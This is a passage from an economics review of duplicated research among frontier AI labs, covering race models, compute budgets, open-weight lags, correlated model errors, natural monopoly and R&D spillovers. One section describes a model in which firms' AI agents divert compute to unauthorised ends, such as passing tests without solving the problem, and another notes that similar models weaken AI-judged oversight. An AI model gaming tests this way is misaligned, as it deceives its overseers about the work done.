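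Gan and Polborn agree that the first rival adds much danger. Going from five labs to four has no effect in Gan's calculation and slightly increases the danger in Polborn's. Neither result supports blocking a new entrant or merging two of several labs just to reduce the number of labs. The case for consolidation is much stronger if it ends the race.

### When expanding AI capacity reduces danger

Most of these models treat slower development as the way to reduce danger. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) instead studies the danger that arises when firms' AI agents use some of their computing capacity for tasks that the owners did not authorise. For example, an agent might use it to pass a test without solving the problem that the test was meant to measure. A shared loss becomes more likely as the total capacity that agents divert increases.

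In an economy with one industry, firms may install too much AI capacity because each ignores how its investment adds to the common risk. A small cut by all of them would then raise welfare. Market prices provide some protection when agents do less useful work. Firms then hire fewer people and wages fall, which makes useful AI work more profitable. Since the agents in the model also respond to profit, they return some capacity to useful work. A high risk of loss weakens this effect, because a loss would reduce profits but not an agent's score for passing a test.

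With two industries, a coordinated expansion can raise welfare. In Pinter's example, one industry makes software and the other makes devices, and customers need both. More AI capacity in the device industry increases the supply of devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Software agents then do more useful work. Diversion can fall more in the software industry than it rises in the device industry, in which case total danger falls as output grows. The effect disappears if customers can easily replace software with devices.

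This is a hypothetical numerical example, and it does not show that current AI investment is too low. In the example, a small charge on AI capacity raises welfare in one industry and lowers it in the other, which suggests that a uniform limit on capacity could be the wrong rule. Pinter also found that shifting some spending from capacity to checking the agents' work could lower risk without reducing useful production. Putting more firms' AI under one controller could increase or reduce diversion, so a merger would not necessarily solve this problem.

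### How far the results depend on assumed risk

None of these models estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe from data. Gan's 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 25% from forecasters' estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. Below a full-speed risk of about 12%, Gan's explanation of the race fails, because discounting and disregard for others would already make labs go faster than the assumed 50% research share implies. The 69-month figure and the shares assigned to the contest therefore cannot simply be applied to the level of risk a typical surveyed researcher expects.

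The benefit of waiting also depends on how quickly safety knowledge improves. Gan assumes that this knowledge grows at a steady rate while capability research almost stops, and that half of the growth needs no dedicated safety computing. If researchers could learn little about controlling advanced models without building them, a long delay would achieve less. If safety knowledge did not grow at all, slowing down would only prolong exposure to danger, so in the model neither racing labs nor a common rule would slow development.

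Gan's common rule maximises the labs' joint profit, so it is not the social optimum. It leaves out customers, who would get better services later, and members of the public, who would suffer in a catastrophe without sharing in the prize. Counting customers' benefits would favour a faster pace, and counting the public's losses a slower one.

Suppose that everything people stand to lose in a catastrophe is worth $500 trillion, and that each month of delay costs customers and labs $5 trillion in benefits. Waiting a month would then be worthwhile if it raised the chance of survival by at least 1%, compared with 0.25% under Gan's rule and 8.3% in the race. In Gan's model, the takeoff period would last 37 to 55 months, well short of 69 months but at least twice as long as the race. If delay cost $40 trillion a month instead, the best pace would be close to the racing labs' pace.

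## Observations of the labs: how much of their work overlaps

In most of the models above, the cost of an extra lab depends on how closely its work resembles other labs' work. Labs do not publish their experiment records, so outsiders have to infer the overlap from budgets, release dates and the behaviour of finished AI models.

### How labs divide their research budgets

Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' research compute went to final training runs. For the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total research compute from documents the companies filed before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate by Epoch AI.

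| Company | Period | Research compute | Share on final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 to Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $189 million |

Denain and Wu estimated the cost of a final run by dividing the number of arithmetic operations it needed by the speed the chips achieved, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by the hourly rent. Suppose a run needs 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and each chip can do about 10¹⁵ a second but achieves a quarter of that. The run takes about 3.3 million chip-hours, which cost $6.7 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu assumed that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their top speed in the main stage of training and rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour, so their highest possible estimate for a run is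 almost five times the lowest.

Because final training runs account for so little of the spending, a rival that learned which ideas work without running the experiments could build a similar model for a fraction of the leader's total cost. This is the basis of fast following, in which a lab matches a rival's capability some months later at much lower cost.

Followers that skip experiments should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to use as training material. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model's final run, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies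 are too few to settle the question.

Both followers still spent more than three-quarters of their research compute on work other than final training runs. Some of that spending probably went to rediscovering what OpenAI or Google already knew, and some went to data, unreleased models and new ideas. Company accounts don't separate the repeated work from the rest.

Other teams can copy important advances quickly. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. Several labs released their own within months, some using several times less training compute.

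Epoch AI roughly estimates that training on a leading model's output can reduce the compute needed several-fold. That probably doesn't make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. A model trained this way is also weaker if it is much smaller than the original. On one mathematics test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 80%, a mid-sized model trained on its output scored 73%, and a very small one scored 29%.

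### How close together the labs arrive

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported five models from three labs within three points of each other (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 168, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so three points represent about two and a half months of progress.

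Larger leads can also disappear quickly. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That was five points above the old record, or about four months of progress at the usual pace. By 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes them as the top two models on the index.

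OpenAI had no time to build its model by copying Fable 5.2, because a new training run takes around three months. The two labs must have worked towards the same level of ability in parallel. Models with similar scores can still have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had scored 167. A customer who needs both kinds of work may benefit from access to both models.

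Imitation is easier to see among open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the date each model became available with the earlier date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
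| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The lag grows every day until a better open-weight model comes out. By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177.

The lag differs on other tests. Epoch AI put the average since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index, although the index usually takes nearly seven months to rise that much. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in October at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the shorter figures may overstate how much followers have caught up.

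A short lag could mean that a follower copied well or that it was already doing the same work. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after the first closed model to reach the same level, which left little time for a full training run. Its developers may have used the closed model's output in the last stages of training, but they must have done most of the work before that model came out, on their own or by learning from older models.

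### What imitation saves and what it discourages

Quick imitation reduces duplicated spending among labs. Suppose a leader spends $5 billion to develop a new capability, and a follower that learns from the result can match it for $1 billion. Together they spend $6 billion, compared with $10 billion if the follower had to repeat all the research.

Imitation also shortens the period when the leader can charge more than its rivals. If being ahead earns the leader an extra $1 billion a month, a six-month lead brings in $6 billion, which covers the research. A three-month lead brings in only $3 billion, which does not, so a lab that expected this would not start the research. Customers would then lose the new capability, which could be worth far more to them than the $4 billion saved by copying.

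Labs still benefit from going first. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, many people still pay for the most intelligent model, but the price of a task collapses once an open-weight model can do it. A leader's advantage therefore lasts longest on the hardest tasks, and the leader has to renew it with each new model. This gives labs a reason to keep spending on research, but also to rush.

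Leading labs could protect their rewards by selling their best models only to selected customers or keeping them for internal use. Followers would then have less to copy and would repeat more of the research themselves. Customers would also wait longer for the best models.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

If two labs' research had led them to much the same model, the two models should make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this using 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options.

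In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, pairs of models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same basic design were more alike, and so were more accurate models. In the first set, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones.

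In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) developed another measure of similarity, called CAPA. It adjusts for accuracy and compares the probabilities the models assign to each option. Suppose two models both choose B, but one gives it a probability of 90% and the other 40%. CAPA treats them as less alike than two models that both give it 90%. Kim and colleagues report that this study also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

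Similar mistakes don't prove that labs did the same research. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would agree more often than random guessers. Labs also train on many of the same web pages, and a lab that trains on a rival's output may reproduce the rival's mistakes while doing less research of its own.

Errors in the answer key could also make accurate models look alike. For example, if the key is wrong on 30 questions out of 1,000 and two excellent models answer all 30 correctly, the test counts 30 identical mistakes. If both models also get 30 other questions wrong and give the same wrong answer to a third of them, they agree on 40 of 60 supposed errors, or 67%. Two weaker models with 300 shared errors might agree on only 38%, because the faulty questions make up a smaller share of their errors. These figures are invented, but they show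 how agreement could rise with accuracy even if the models' real mistakes were no more alike.

The tests also leave out failed attempts, and two labs could find different training methods that produce nearly identical answers. Nobody has measured how closely research successes and failures are correlated across frontier labs. Both studies date from 2025, so they don't cover the models that led in late 2026.

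Similarity between labs' models reduces one benefit of having several labs, that one lab's model can check another's. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates weaker models because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants independently at random. Some of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so the models' shared mistakes explain only part of the difference.

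### Parallel work on the Navier–Stokes problem

A dispute in mathematics is an unusually clear case of two teams working on the same question. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

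The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had unpublished work on the problem. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported Buckmaster's accusation that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

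On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, made with extensive help from AI, that infinite speeds can arise without an outside force. Their theorem is stronger than OpenAI's, which needs a force to cause the breakdown. The mathematician Terence Tao discussed the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

Two teams had been working on the same famous problem, and by November the second effort had produced a stronger theorem than the first. In September, one of the two efforts might have seemed redundant, since only one team could be first. The rivalry should not get all the credit for the result, because Buckmaster and Alpöge might have found the stronger theorem anyway, perhaps sooner without the dispute.

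How to classify OpenAI's effort also depends on whether it was independent. If OpenAI acted on a rumour, it was fast following, though it published before the original team. If it did not, the two teams duplicated work without knowing it. Even in mathematics, where anyone can read both proofs, outsiders have not been able to determine which happened. Disputes over credit may also make researchers less willing to discuss unfinished work, which would make other teams more likely to repeat it.

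### What labs keep from one another

The secrecy that leads labs to repeat each other's work grew after ChatGPT's release. Vipra and Korinek (2024), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, give Google as an example. Open-weight developers keep secrets too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. Other labs can run these models but would have to work out for themselves how to make one.

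A recent assessment of Anthropic suggests that some of the hidden information is valuable. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluator METR (2026) used internal company data to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR estimated that, on well-specified tasks, they were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and thought that AI's help with research probably explained most of the increase. Before the report was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers.

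If Anthropic is right, its rivals must either discover the same things themselves or do without them. The rivals' extra work is a drawback of secrecy. When faster progress is dangerous, though, the benefit of delaying them may outweigh the extra work. Withholding the evidence also protects Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed to the decision.

Partial secrecy can also cause duplicated work. If news of a success gets out without the technical details, several labs may separately work out how the first one did it.

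### Whether one lab could serve the market more cheaply

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it at a lower cost than two or more firms could. In symbols, if C is the cost of producing a given amount, then

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the amounts that two separate firms would produce. If AI fits this definition, having several labs raises the cost of serving customers even when each lab is well run.

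Vipra and Korinek saw strong pressure towards concentration, because a lab with more customers spreads the fixed cost of training more widely. One model can also write code, edit text and plan holidays, which spreads that cost over many markets. They expected a few labs to have some market power at the frontier and many firms to compete fiercely behind it. They also warned that a lab whose AI could improve itself without human help might keep increasing its lead.

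Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, where they argue mainly that training costs are modest compared with the size of the market. They describe a market in which $1 billion of training and $5 billion of computing for customers bring in more than $10 billion. They also object that earlier analyses, including RAND's *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024), came before reasoning models and DeepSeek's cheap releases.

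A market with those costs is still a natural monopoly by the strict definition, because one lab would spend $6 billion, while two labs that each trained a model and split the customers would spend $7 billion. Goldstein and Salib point out that a factory eventually reaches capacity, after which a second firm may be able to build the next one just as cheaply. That applies to data centres, but a trained model can run on any number of computers. Their case is stronger as an argument that competition is well worth the extra $1 billion.

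Duplication looks more expensive once research is included. According to figures Downing reported, serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026. If a second lab had to repeat all the other spending, two labs would cost at least two-thirds more than one. If the second lab could avoid four-fifths of that spending by copying, two labs might cost only about 13% more. The saving from having a single lab therefore depends mostly on how much research a second lab has to repeat.

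Goldstein and Salib expect copying to remain cheap. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, while DeepSeek reported spending about $5 million on the final training of V3, a better model released in late 2024. Critics reply that the $5 million leaves out the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research, and that anyone can now train a model like V3 for about $5 million because DeepSeek has published its method. This is a good argument about the cost of copying, but it doesn't show how much a lab must spend to find a new method.

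They also cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of given quality halves every eight months, or falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Vipra and Korinek report that spending on compute for the most advanced models was growing by a factor of about 3.1 a year. Both trends can hold at once, making it cheap to match last year's best model while building this year's gets more expensive. Goldstein and Salib's argument is therefore strongest where customers will accept a slightly older model, and Vipra and Korinek's is strongest where they insist on the newest.

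Experience since 2024 partly supports each side. In February 2024, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored about 90 on a widely used knowledge test, and no other lab's model scored above 82. Anthropic, then at 78.5, has since reached the top, so the early leaders could not keep everyone else out, but the number of labs at the top is still small. Prices have also fallen quickly. According to Goldstein and Salib, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens for GPT-5 in August 2025, compared with $10 for its less capable predecessor, o3, in January 2025.

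The two sides also disagree about the value of having many users. Goldstein and Salib argue that labs now improve their models mainly by building better training environments, so a large customer base no longer gives a lab a decisive advantage in data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could gain an advantage by training directly on user feedback. If that works well, the lab with the most customers could improve the fastest.

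The definition of natural monopoly compares only the costs of supplying a product that firms already know how to make, so it leaves out the value of having a second lab in case the first one's research fails.

### What outsiders cannot measure

Nobody outside the labs knows how much of their research answers questions that another lab has already settled. OpenAI spent $4.5 billion outside final training runs in 2024, and almost none or nearly all of that could have gone to repeated work. Measuring the overlap would require records from at least two labs, showing what each tested, when, at what cost and with what result.

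Even with those records, someone would have to decide which repeats were wasteful, since an idea that failed in one lab's model may work in another's. The comparison would also have to include informal knowledge. A lab may skip an experiment because a new employee remembers that it failed elsewhere.

Release dates also don't reliably show which lab finished first because, as Raschka notes, a lab may have reached a given score with a private model well before the public saw it. A model released three months after a rival's could be a copy, or its developer could have finished it first and delayed its release to test it for safety.

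## Statistical and historical studies of other industries

Other industries leave better records of their research than frontier labs do. Companies file patents and accounts, drug firms announce failed trials, and biologists upload their results to a shared database that records the date. Economists have used these records to estimate whether firms do too much research, how racing affects its quality, and when rivals gain by working together.

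### Research as a whole

Jones and Williams (1998), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, describe an economy's output of new ideas as

new ideas = c × R^λ × A^φ

where c is a constant, R is research spending, A is the stock of existing ideas, λ measures crowding and φ measures how much past discoveries help new ones. If λ is 1, doubling research spending doubles the flow of ideas. If λ is 0.5, doubling it adds only 41%, because more teams are working on the same things. Each firm ignores this effect and does too much research as a result. A positive φ is a spillover to later researchers, which pushes the other way.

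Jones and Williams used earlier studies that compared industries' productivity growth with their research spending, rather than measuring λ directly. The estimated return averaged about 28% a year for an industry's own research, and nearly 100% in studies that also counted research by its suppliers. Crowding has already lowered these figures, since the spending includes any repeated work.

Society should keep adding research until its return falls to what other investments earn. In this model, if the measured return on research is some multiple of the return on other investments, the best level of research is at least that multiple of the actual level. In a 1997 working paper, Jones and Williams divided a 28% return on research by the stock market's long-run return of 7% and concluded that the best level was at least four times the actual one. The published version puts the best level at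 two to four times the actual one, or more.

*Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 2000) puts duplication, spillovers, business stealing and the benefits that customers keep into a single model. In most cases, the model again shows the economy doing too little research. The exceptions occur when heavy duplication coincides with high interest rates. Frontier AI might meet both conditions if labs repeat much of each other's work and investors demand high returns for the risk. But the model covers a whole economy, which could do too little research overall even if one industry does too much.

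### Separating spillovers from business stealing

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, found a way to measure spillovers and business stealing separately. They used patents to calculate how close each pair of firms was in technology, and sales to calculate how close the pair was in the market. An earlier draft gives the example of IBM, Apple, Motorola and Intel, which all patented in similar fields. Only IBM and Apple competed in personal computers, and only Intel and Motorola competed in chips. If Intel's research makes Apple more productive, the likely cause is a spillover. If IBM's research lowers Apple's market value, business stealing is a likely cause.

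The measure of closeness runs from 0, for firms with no field in common, to 1, for firms that spread their patents across fields in the same proportions. A firm that patents only in software and a firm that divides its patents equally between software and chips would score 0.71.

A promising new technology could make related firms do more research and become more productive at the same time, which would look like a spillover. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in federal and state tax credits, which make research cheaper for some firms for reasons mostly unrelated to their technology's promise.

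Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended the data from 705 US firms to 1,985 and from 2001 to 2015. They calculated

private return = q × (a + b/2)

social return = q × (a + s)

where q is a firm's annual sales per dollar of accumulated research. The other letters describe what happens when accumulated research grows by 1%. The firm's output rises by a% if the research is its own and by s% if it comes from firms with similar technology, and its market value falls by b% if the research comes from product rivals. Only half of b enters the formula because Lucking and colleagues assumed that half of the lost value reflects lower output and half lower prices.

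They estimated q at 2.345, a at 0.015, b at 0.086 and s at 0.231. The table splits the resulting returns into their parts.

| Percentage points a year | Private return | Social return |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's own productivity | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Output taken from rivals | 10.1 | 0 |
| Spillovers to other firms | 0 | 54.2 |
| Total | 13.6 | 57.7 |

About three-quarters of the private return comes at rivals' expense, so business stealing is a large part of why these firms do research. The social return is four times the private one because the spillovers are much larger than the business-stealing effect. Bloom and colleagues' original sample gave similar results, with a social return of 55.0% and a private return of 20.7%.

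If business stealing stayed the same, the private return would exceed the social return only once spillovers fell below a fifth of their estimated size. Frontier labs' secrecy reduces spillovers, while fast following increases them, and nobody has measured the net effect. Business stealing could also be stronger than average in frontier AI. Among the high-tech industries that Bloom and colleagues compared, it was strongest in pharmaceuticals. Lucking and colleagues suggest this is because of "me-too" drugs, which closely resemble existing drugs and take some of their sales. A chatbot that matches a rival's may take sales in a similar way.

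The same data give some evidence of racing. When product rivals' accumulated research grew by 10%, a firm raised its own ratio of research to sales by about 0.5%, and by 2010–15 this response had grown to about 0.8%. Both responses are small, so the average American firm was far from the all-out races that theorists describe.

Booms can distort these estimates. During the dotcom boom, the apparent benefit of related firms' research to a company's market value was 48% larger than in the late 1980s, and the apparent harm from rivals' research was 38% smaller. Lucking and colleagues attribute this to investors' enthusiasm for firms that did a lot of research. The estimated spillovers to productivity, which the social return depends on, changed much less. A study based on AI companies' share prices in 2026 could be distorted by similar enthusiasm.

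### Why a high average return does not settle the number of rivals

*A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, by Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers, reports large social returns from several different methods of estimation. In their own estimate, Jones and Summers compared the value of productivity growth with the whole cost of research, and found it hard to get below $4 of benefit per dollar spent. That cost includes every failed and repeated project, so research as a whole is worth doing despite its waste. But the average could still be $4 if a tenth of the money achieved nothing and the rest returned about $4.44 per dollar.

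Suppose four labs each spend $10 billion. The first creates $30 billion of value, the second adds $18 billion, the third adds $12 billion, and the fourth, which mostly repeats the others' work, adds $6 billion. Together they spend $40 billion and create $66 billion of value, an average return of 65%, but the fourth lab costs society $4 billion more than it adds.

Bloom and colleagues' method comes closer to the right question because it estimates the value of slightly more research, but it assumes that existing firms do the extra research and that these firms are all the same size and equally close to one another. A new lab must also build a research organisation and hire staff, and these costs are the main source of waste in the theory of excess entry. An industry can therefore need more research even when too many firms are already doing it.

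The method also captures little of the value of variety. Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms produce lower social returns because they work in technological niches, where few others can use their results. A small lab with an unusual approach would score poorly for the same reason, even if its work provided valuable insurance in case the more common approaches failed.

Duplication does not appear separately in any of these returns. If two firms discover the same thing, the second discovery makes research look less productive. When Lucking and colleagues relate their results to models of economic growth, they assume there is no crowding, because economists disagree about how large it is.

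### Racing for credit in structural biology

Studies of a single field can identify teams that were doing the same work. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it hidden until the article appears two to six months later. The bank's records therefore show when two teams finished the same protein without knowing about each other.

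*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found 1,611 priority races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. Losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish, and their papers received 21% fewer citations. The loser therefore gets about 44% of the two papers' combined citations, whereas many race models assume that the winner takes all.

Structural biologists overestimate both the risk of being scooped and the damage it does. In a survey of 822 of them, the average respondent put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, when the actual figure was about 3%. Respondents also expected to lose 59% of their citations if scooped.

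Mistaken beliefs like these can make a race more wasteful. In the simplest contest between two equals, the rivals together spend half the gap between the winner's reward and the loser's. If there are 100 citations to share, the actual split is about 56 to 44, and rivals who expected that split would spend effort worth 6 citations. If they expected the loser to get 59% fewer than the winner, a split of about 71 to 29, they would spend effort worth 21. A lab that overestimates how much it would lose by coming second would also overspend.

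A losing team can also turn some of what looks like duplication into new research. Hill and Stein looked at teams that had collected their data but were still working on the protein's structure when a rival published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to upload their results than teams scooped after uploading. They tended to add more structures, write more about what the protein does, and build on the winner's findings.

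In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied how racing affects the quality of research on protein structures. They used facts known before a project began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations the structure would receive. Projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely to end up in a race than those at the 10th. Teams also finished them more than two months faster, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

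Hill and Stein tested whether the structures of important proteins are lower in quality simply because those proteins are harder to study. They compared ordinary teams with federally funded groups whose job was to map a wide range of proteins. These groups cared less about being first, and only about a fifth of their structures ever appeared in a journal. The quality of their structures fell less steeply with a protein's importance, which suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation. In a separate survey experiment, scientists from several fields said they would work faster and do fewer checks if they believed a project was very competitive.

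Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, usually by running an entirely new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion between 1971 and the time of their study, equivalent to repeating about 19,000 to 55,000 structures at about $120,000 each. Under a wider range of cost assumptions, the estimate is $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. Haste can therefore cause duplication, because another team has to redo the rushed work.

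This is some of the best evidence that competition makes researchers less careful, and the pressure to publish first resembles the pressure to release a model first. It is weaker evidence of how much less careful competition makes frontier labs. A company with paying customers can suffer from releasing a faulty product in a way that an academic team does not suffer from publishing a blurry structure. A lab can also improve a released model without starting again.

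### Learning from a rival's failure

Hill and Stein note that scientists often fail to report dead ends, so others repeat them. Drug development is a useful comparison because project failures often become public.

When a rival's drug fails, a company has less competition and so more reason to continue its own project, but it also learns that its drug may fail for the same reason. Joshua Krieger's 2021 study *Trials and Terminations* compared companies' decisions before and after news of such failures with decisions on projects that the news did not affect. Learning from the failure outweighed the reduced competition. Companies became more than twice as likely to end a project after a rival failed with a similar technology in the same market.

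The earlier formula for two attempts shows how much this information can be worth. If each project has a chance p of success and the correlation between them is r, the second project's chance falls to p(1 − r) once the first has failed. Suppose p is 30%, r is 0.5, and a company must spend another $100 million to finish a drug that would be worth $400 million. Before a rival's project fails, continuing would gain the company $20 million on average. Afterwards the chance of success is 15%, so continuing would lose $40 million on average, but a company that hadn't heard about the failure would carry on.

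Frontier labs rarely announce abandoned experiments, so they probably miss many savings of this kind. Disclosure would have a drawback, since companies could give up on a good idea too easily when a rival had merely carried it out badly. A failed training method is also harder to interpret than a failed drug trial. Krieger's study shows that companies act on news of failure, but not that they were right to stop every project they ended.

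### Consortia of competing firms

Firms can share some of their research and still compete. In 1987, 14 American chipmakers worried about Japanese competition formed a consortium called SEMATECH, which the US government supported with about $100 million a year. Its members continued to design and sell their own chips. The consortium first tried some joint manufacturing research, then concentrated on improving the equipment they all bought from suppliers.

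*High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, a 1996 study by Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, tested two hypotheses about the semiconductor consortium SEMATECH. Members' total research spending should have risen if the consortium made them pay for research with large spillovers that they would otherwise have neglected, and fallen if it let them share work that each had been doing separately. Using company accounts, Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American chipmakers and found that membership reduced research spending by about 9%, or $300 million a year.

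This is unusually direct evidence that competing firms were paying for the same research. If members learned as much as before, the $300 million was a saving, though taxpayers' contributions offset part of it. Members could also have spent less because they felt less pressure to compete once their rivals became partners, and the accounts alone can't rule that out. Most members were also large, established companies, which might have spent differently from non-members even without a consortium.

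The Japanese government sponsored many research consortia, which can be compared with each other in a way that a single case like SEMATECH can't. For their 2002 study *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara counted participants' patents in each consortium's field before, during and after the project. Consortia did better when they concentrated on basic research and when their members worked on similar technologies, and so had more to learn from each other. They did somewhat worse when members competed for the same customers, although the evidence for this was weaker.

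Frontier labs could learn a lot from each other, but they also compete for the same customers. This evidence suggests that a consortium would be more likely to succeed at studying how models work internally or how to test them for dangerous abilities than at building a commercial coding model. The patent evidence is imperfect, however, because firms can patent more without discovering more, and because officials may have chosen fields that were already advancing.

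### A public project with a private rival

The Human Genome Project, an international public effort, began in 1990 with a planned budget of $3 billion and a target date of 2005. In 1998 a new company, Celera, said it would sequence the human genome in three years for about a tenth of the public project's budget. Within months the public project moved its target up to 2003, and it later sped up its first draft. The two sides announced drafts together in June 2000.

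The public Human Genome Project and Celera sequenced largely the same genome, but competition between them seems to have produced the result sooner. Celera's effort was cheaper partly because it relied on data that the public project posted online daily, which it combined with its own.

Celera charged for access to its data and restricted their use. Heidi Williams's 2013 study *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* compared genes that Celera sequenced first with genes that were public from the start. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%, even though they ended once the public project had sequenced the same genes. The public project therefore did something useful by repeating Celera's work, because it made the results free for everyone. A developer that repeats a closed lab's work and releases the model's weights may bring a similar benefit.

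### Central programmes that paid for parallel paths

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how one organisation can pursue several approaches at once. In 1942 nobody knew the best way to produce material for a bomb, so officials funded several methods. Two separated out the lighter uranium atoms needed for a bomb, one using magnets and the other by passing uranium gas through barriers. A third made plutonium in reactors. Officials abandoned a fourth method, the centrifuge, and later added a fifth, which used heat.

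In the end the uranium methods worked best together. By 1945 the heat plant enriched uranium slightly, the gas plant enriched it further, and the magnets did the final enrichment. A single owner could send material from one plant to the next, which competing companies would have found hard to arrange. Gas separation proved much cheaper, and the government shut down most of the magnets soon after the war, but relying on gas alone in 1942 would have been very risky.

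In 2020 the US government used a looser arrangement for covid-19 vaccines. Operation Warp Speed backed six candidates from separate companies, two for each of three technologies, and paid for manufacturing before the trials had finished. By the end of February 2021, regulators had authorised both messenger-RNA vaccines and one of the two that used a modified virus, but neither protein-based vaccine was ready. A fault in one technology would probably have affected both candidates that used it, so the programme's protection against failure came mainly from using three technologies.

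Money spent on the slower vaccines was not necessarily wasted, because nobody knew in advance which would be slow. With an epidemic costing billions of dollars a day, even a small chance of an earlier vaccine could justify another factory. But both programmes are famous because they succeeded, and two successes are weak evidence of how often central programmes choose well.

### How frontier AI differs

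Most of these studies relied on public records that have no close equivalent in AI. Bloom and colleagues' method needs patents to show who works on what, but frontier labs keep much of their knowledge secret. The method also needs firms that are close in technology but not in the market, or the reverse. The leading labs are close in both, so it would be hard to tell how much of one lab's effect on another came from spillovers and how much from lost customers.

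AI also moves faster than the drug industry. A drug patent can protect a discovery for years, whereas an AI lab may lose its lead within weeks or months, and it may learn of a rival's result too late to avoid repeating the work.

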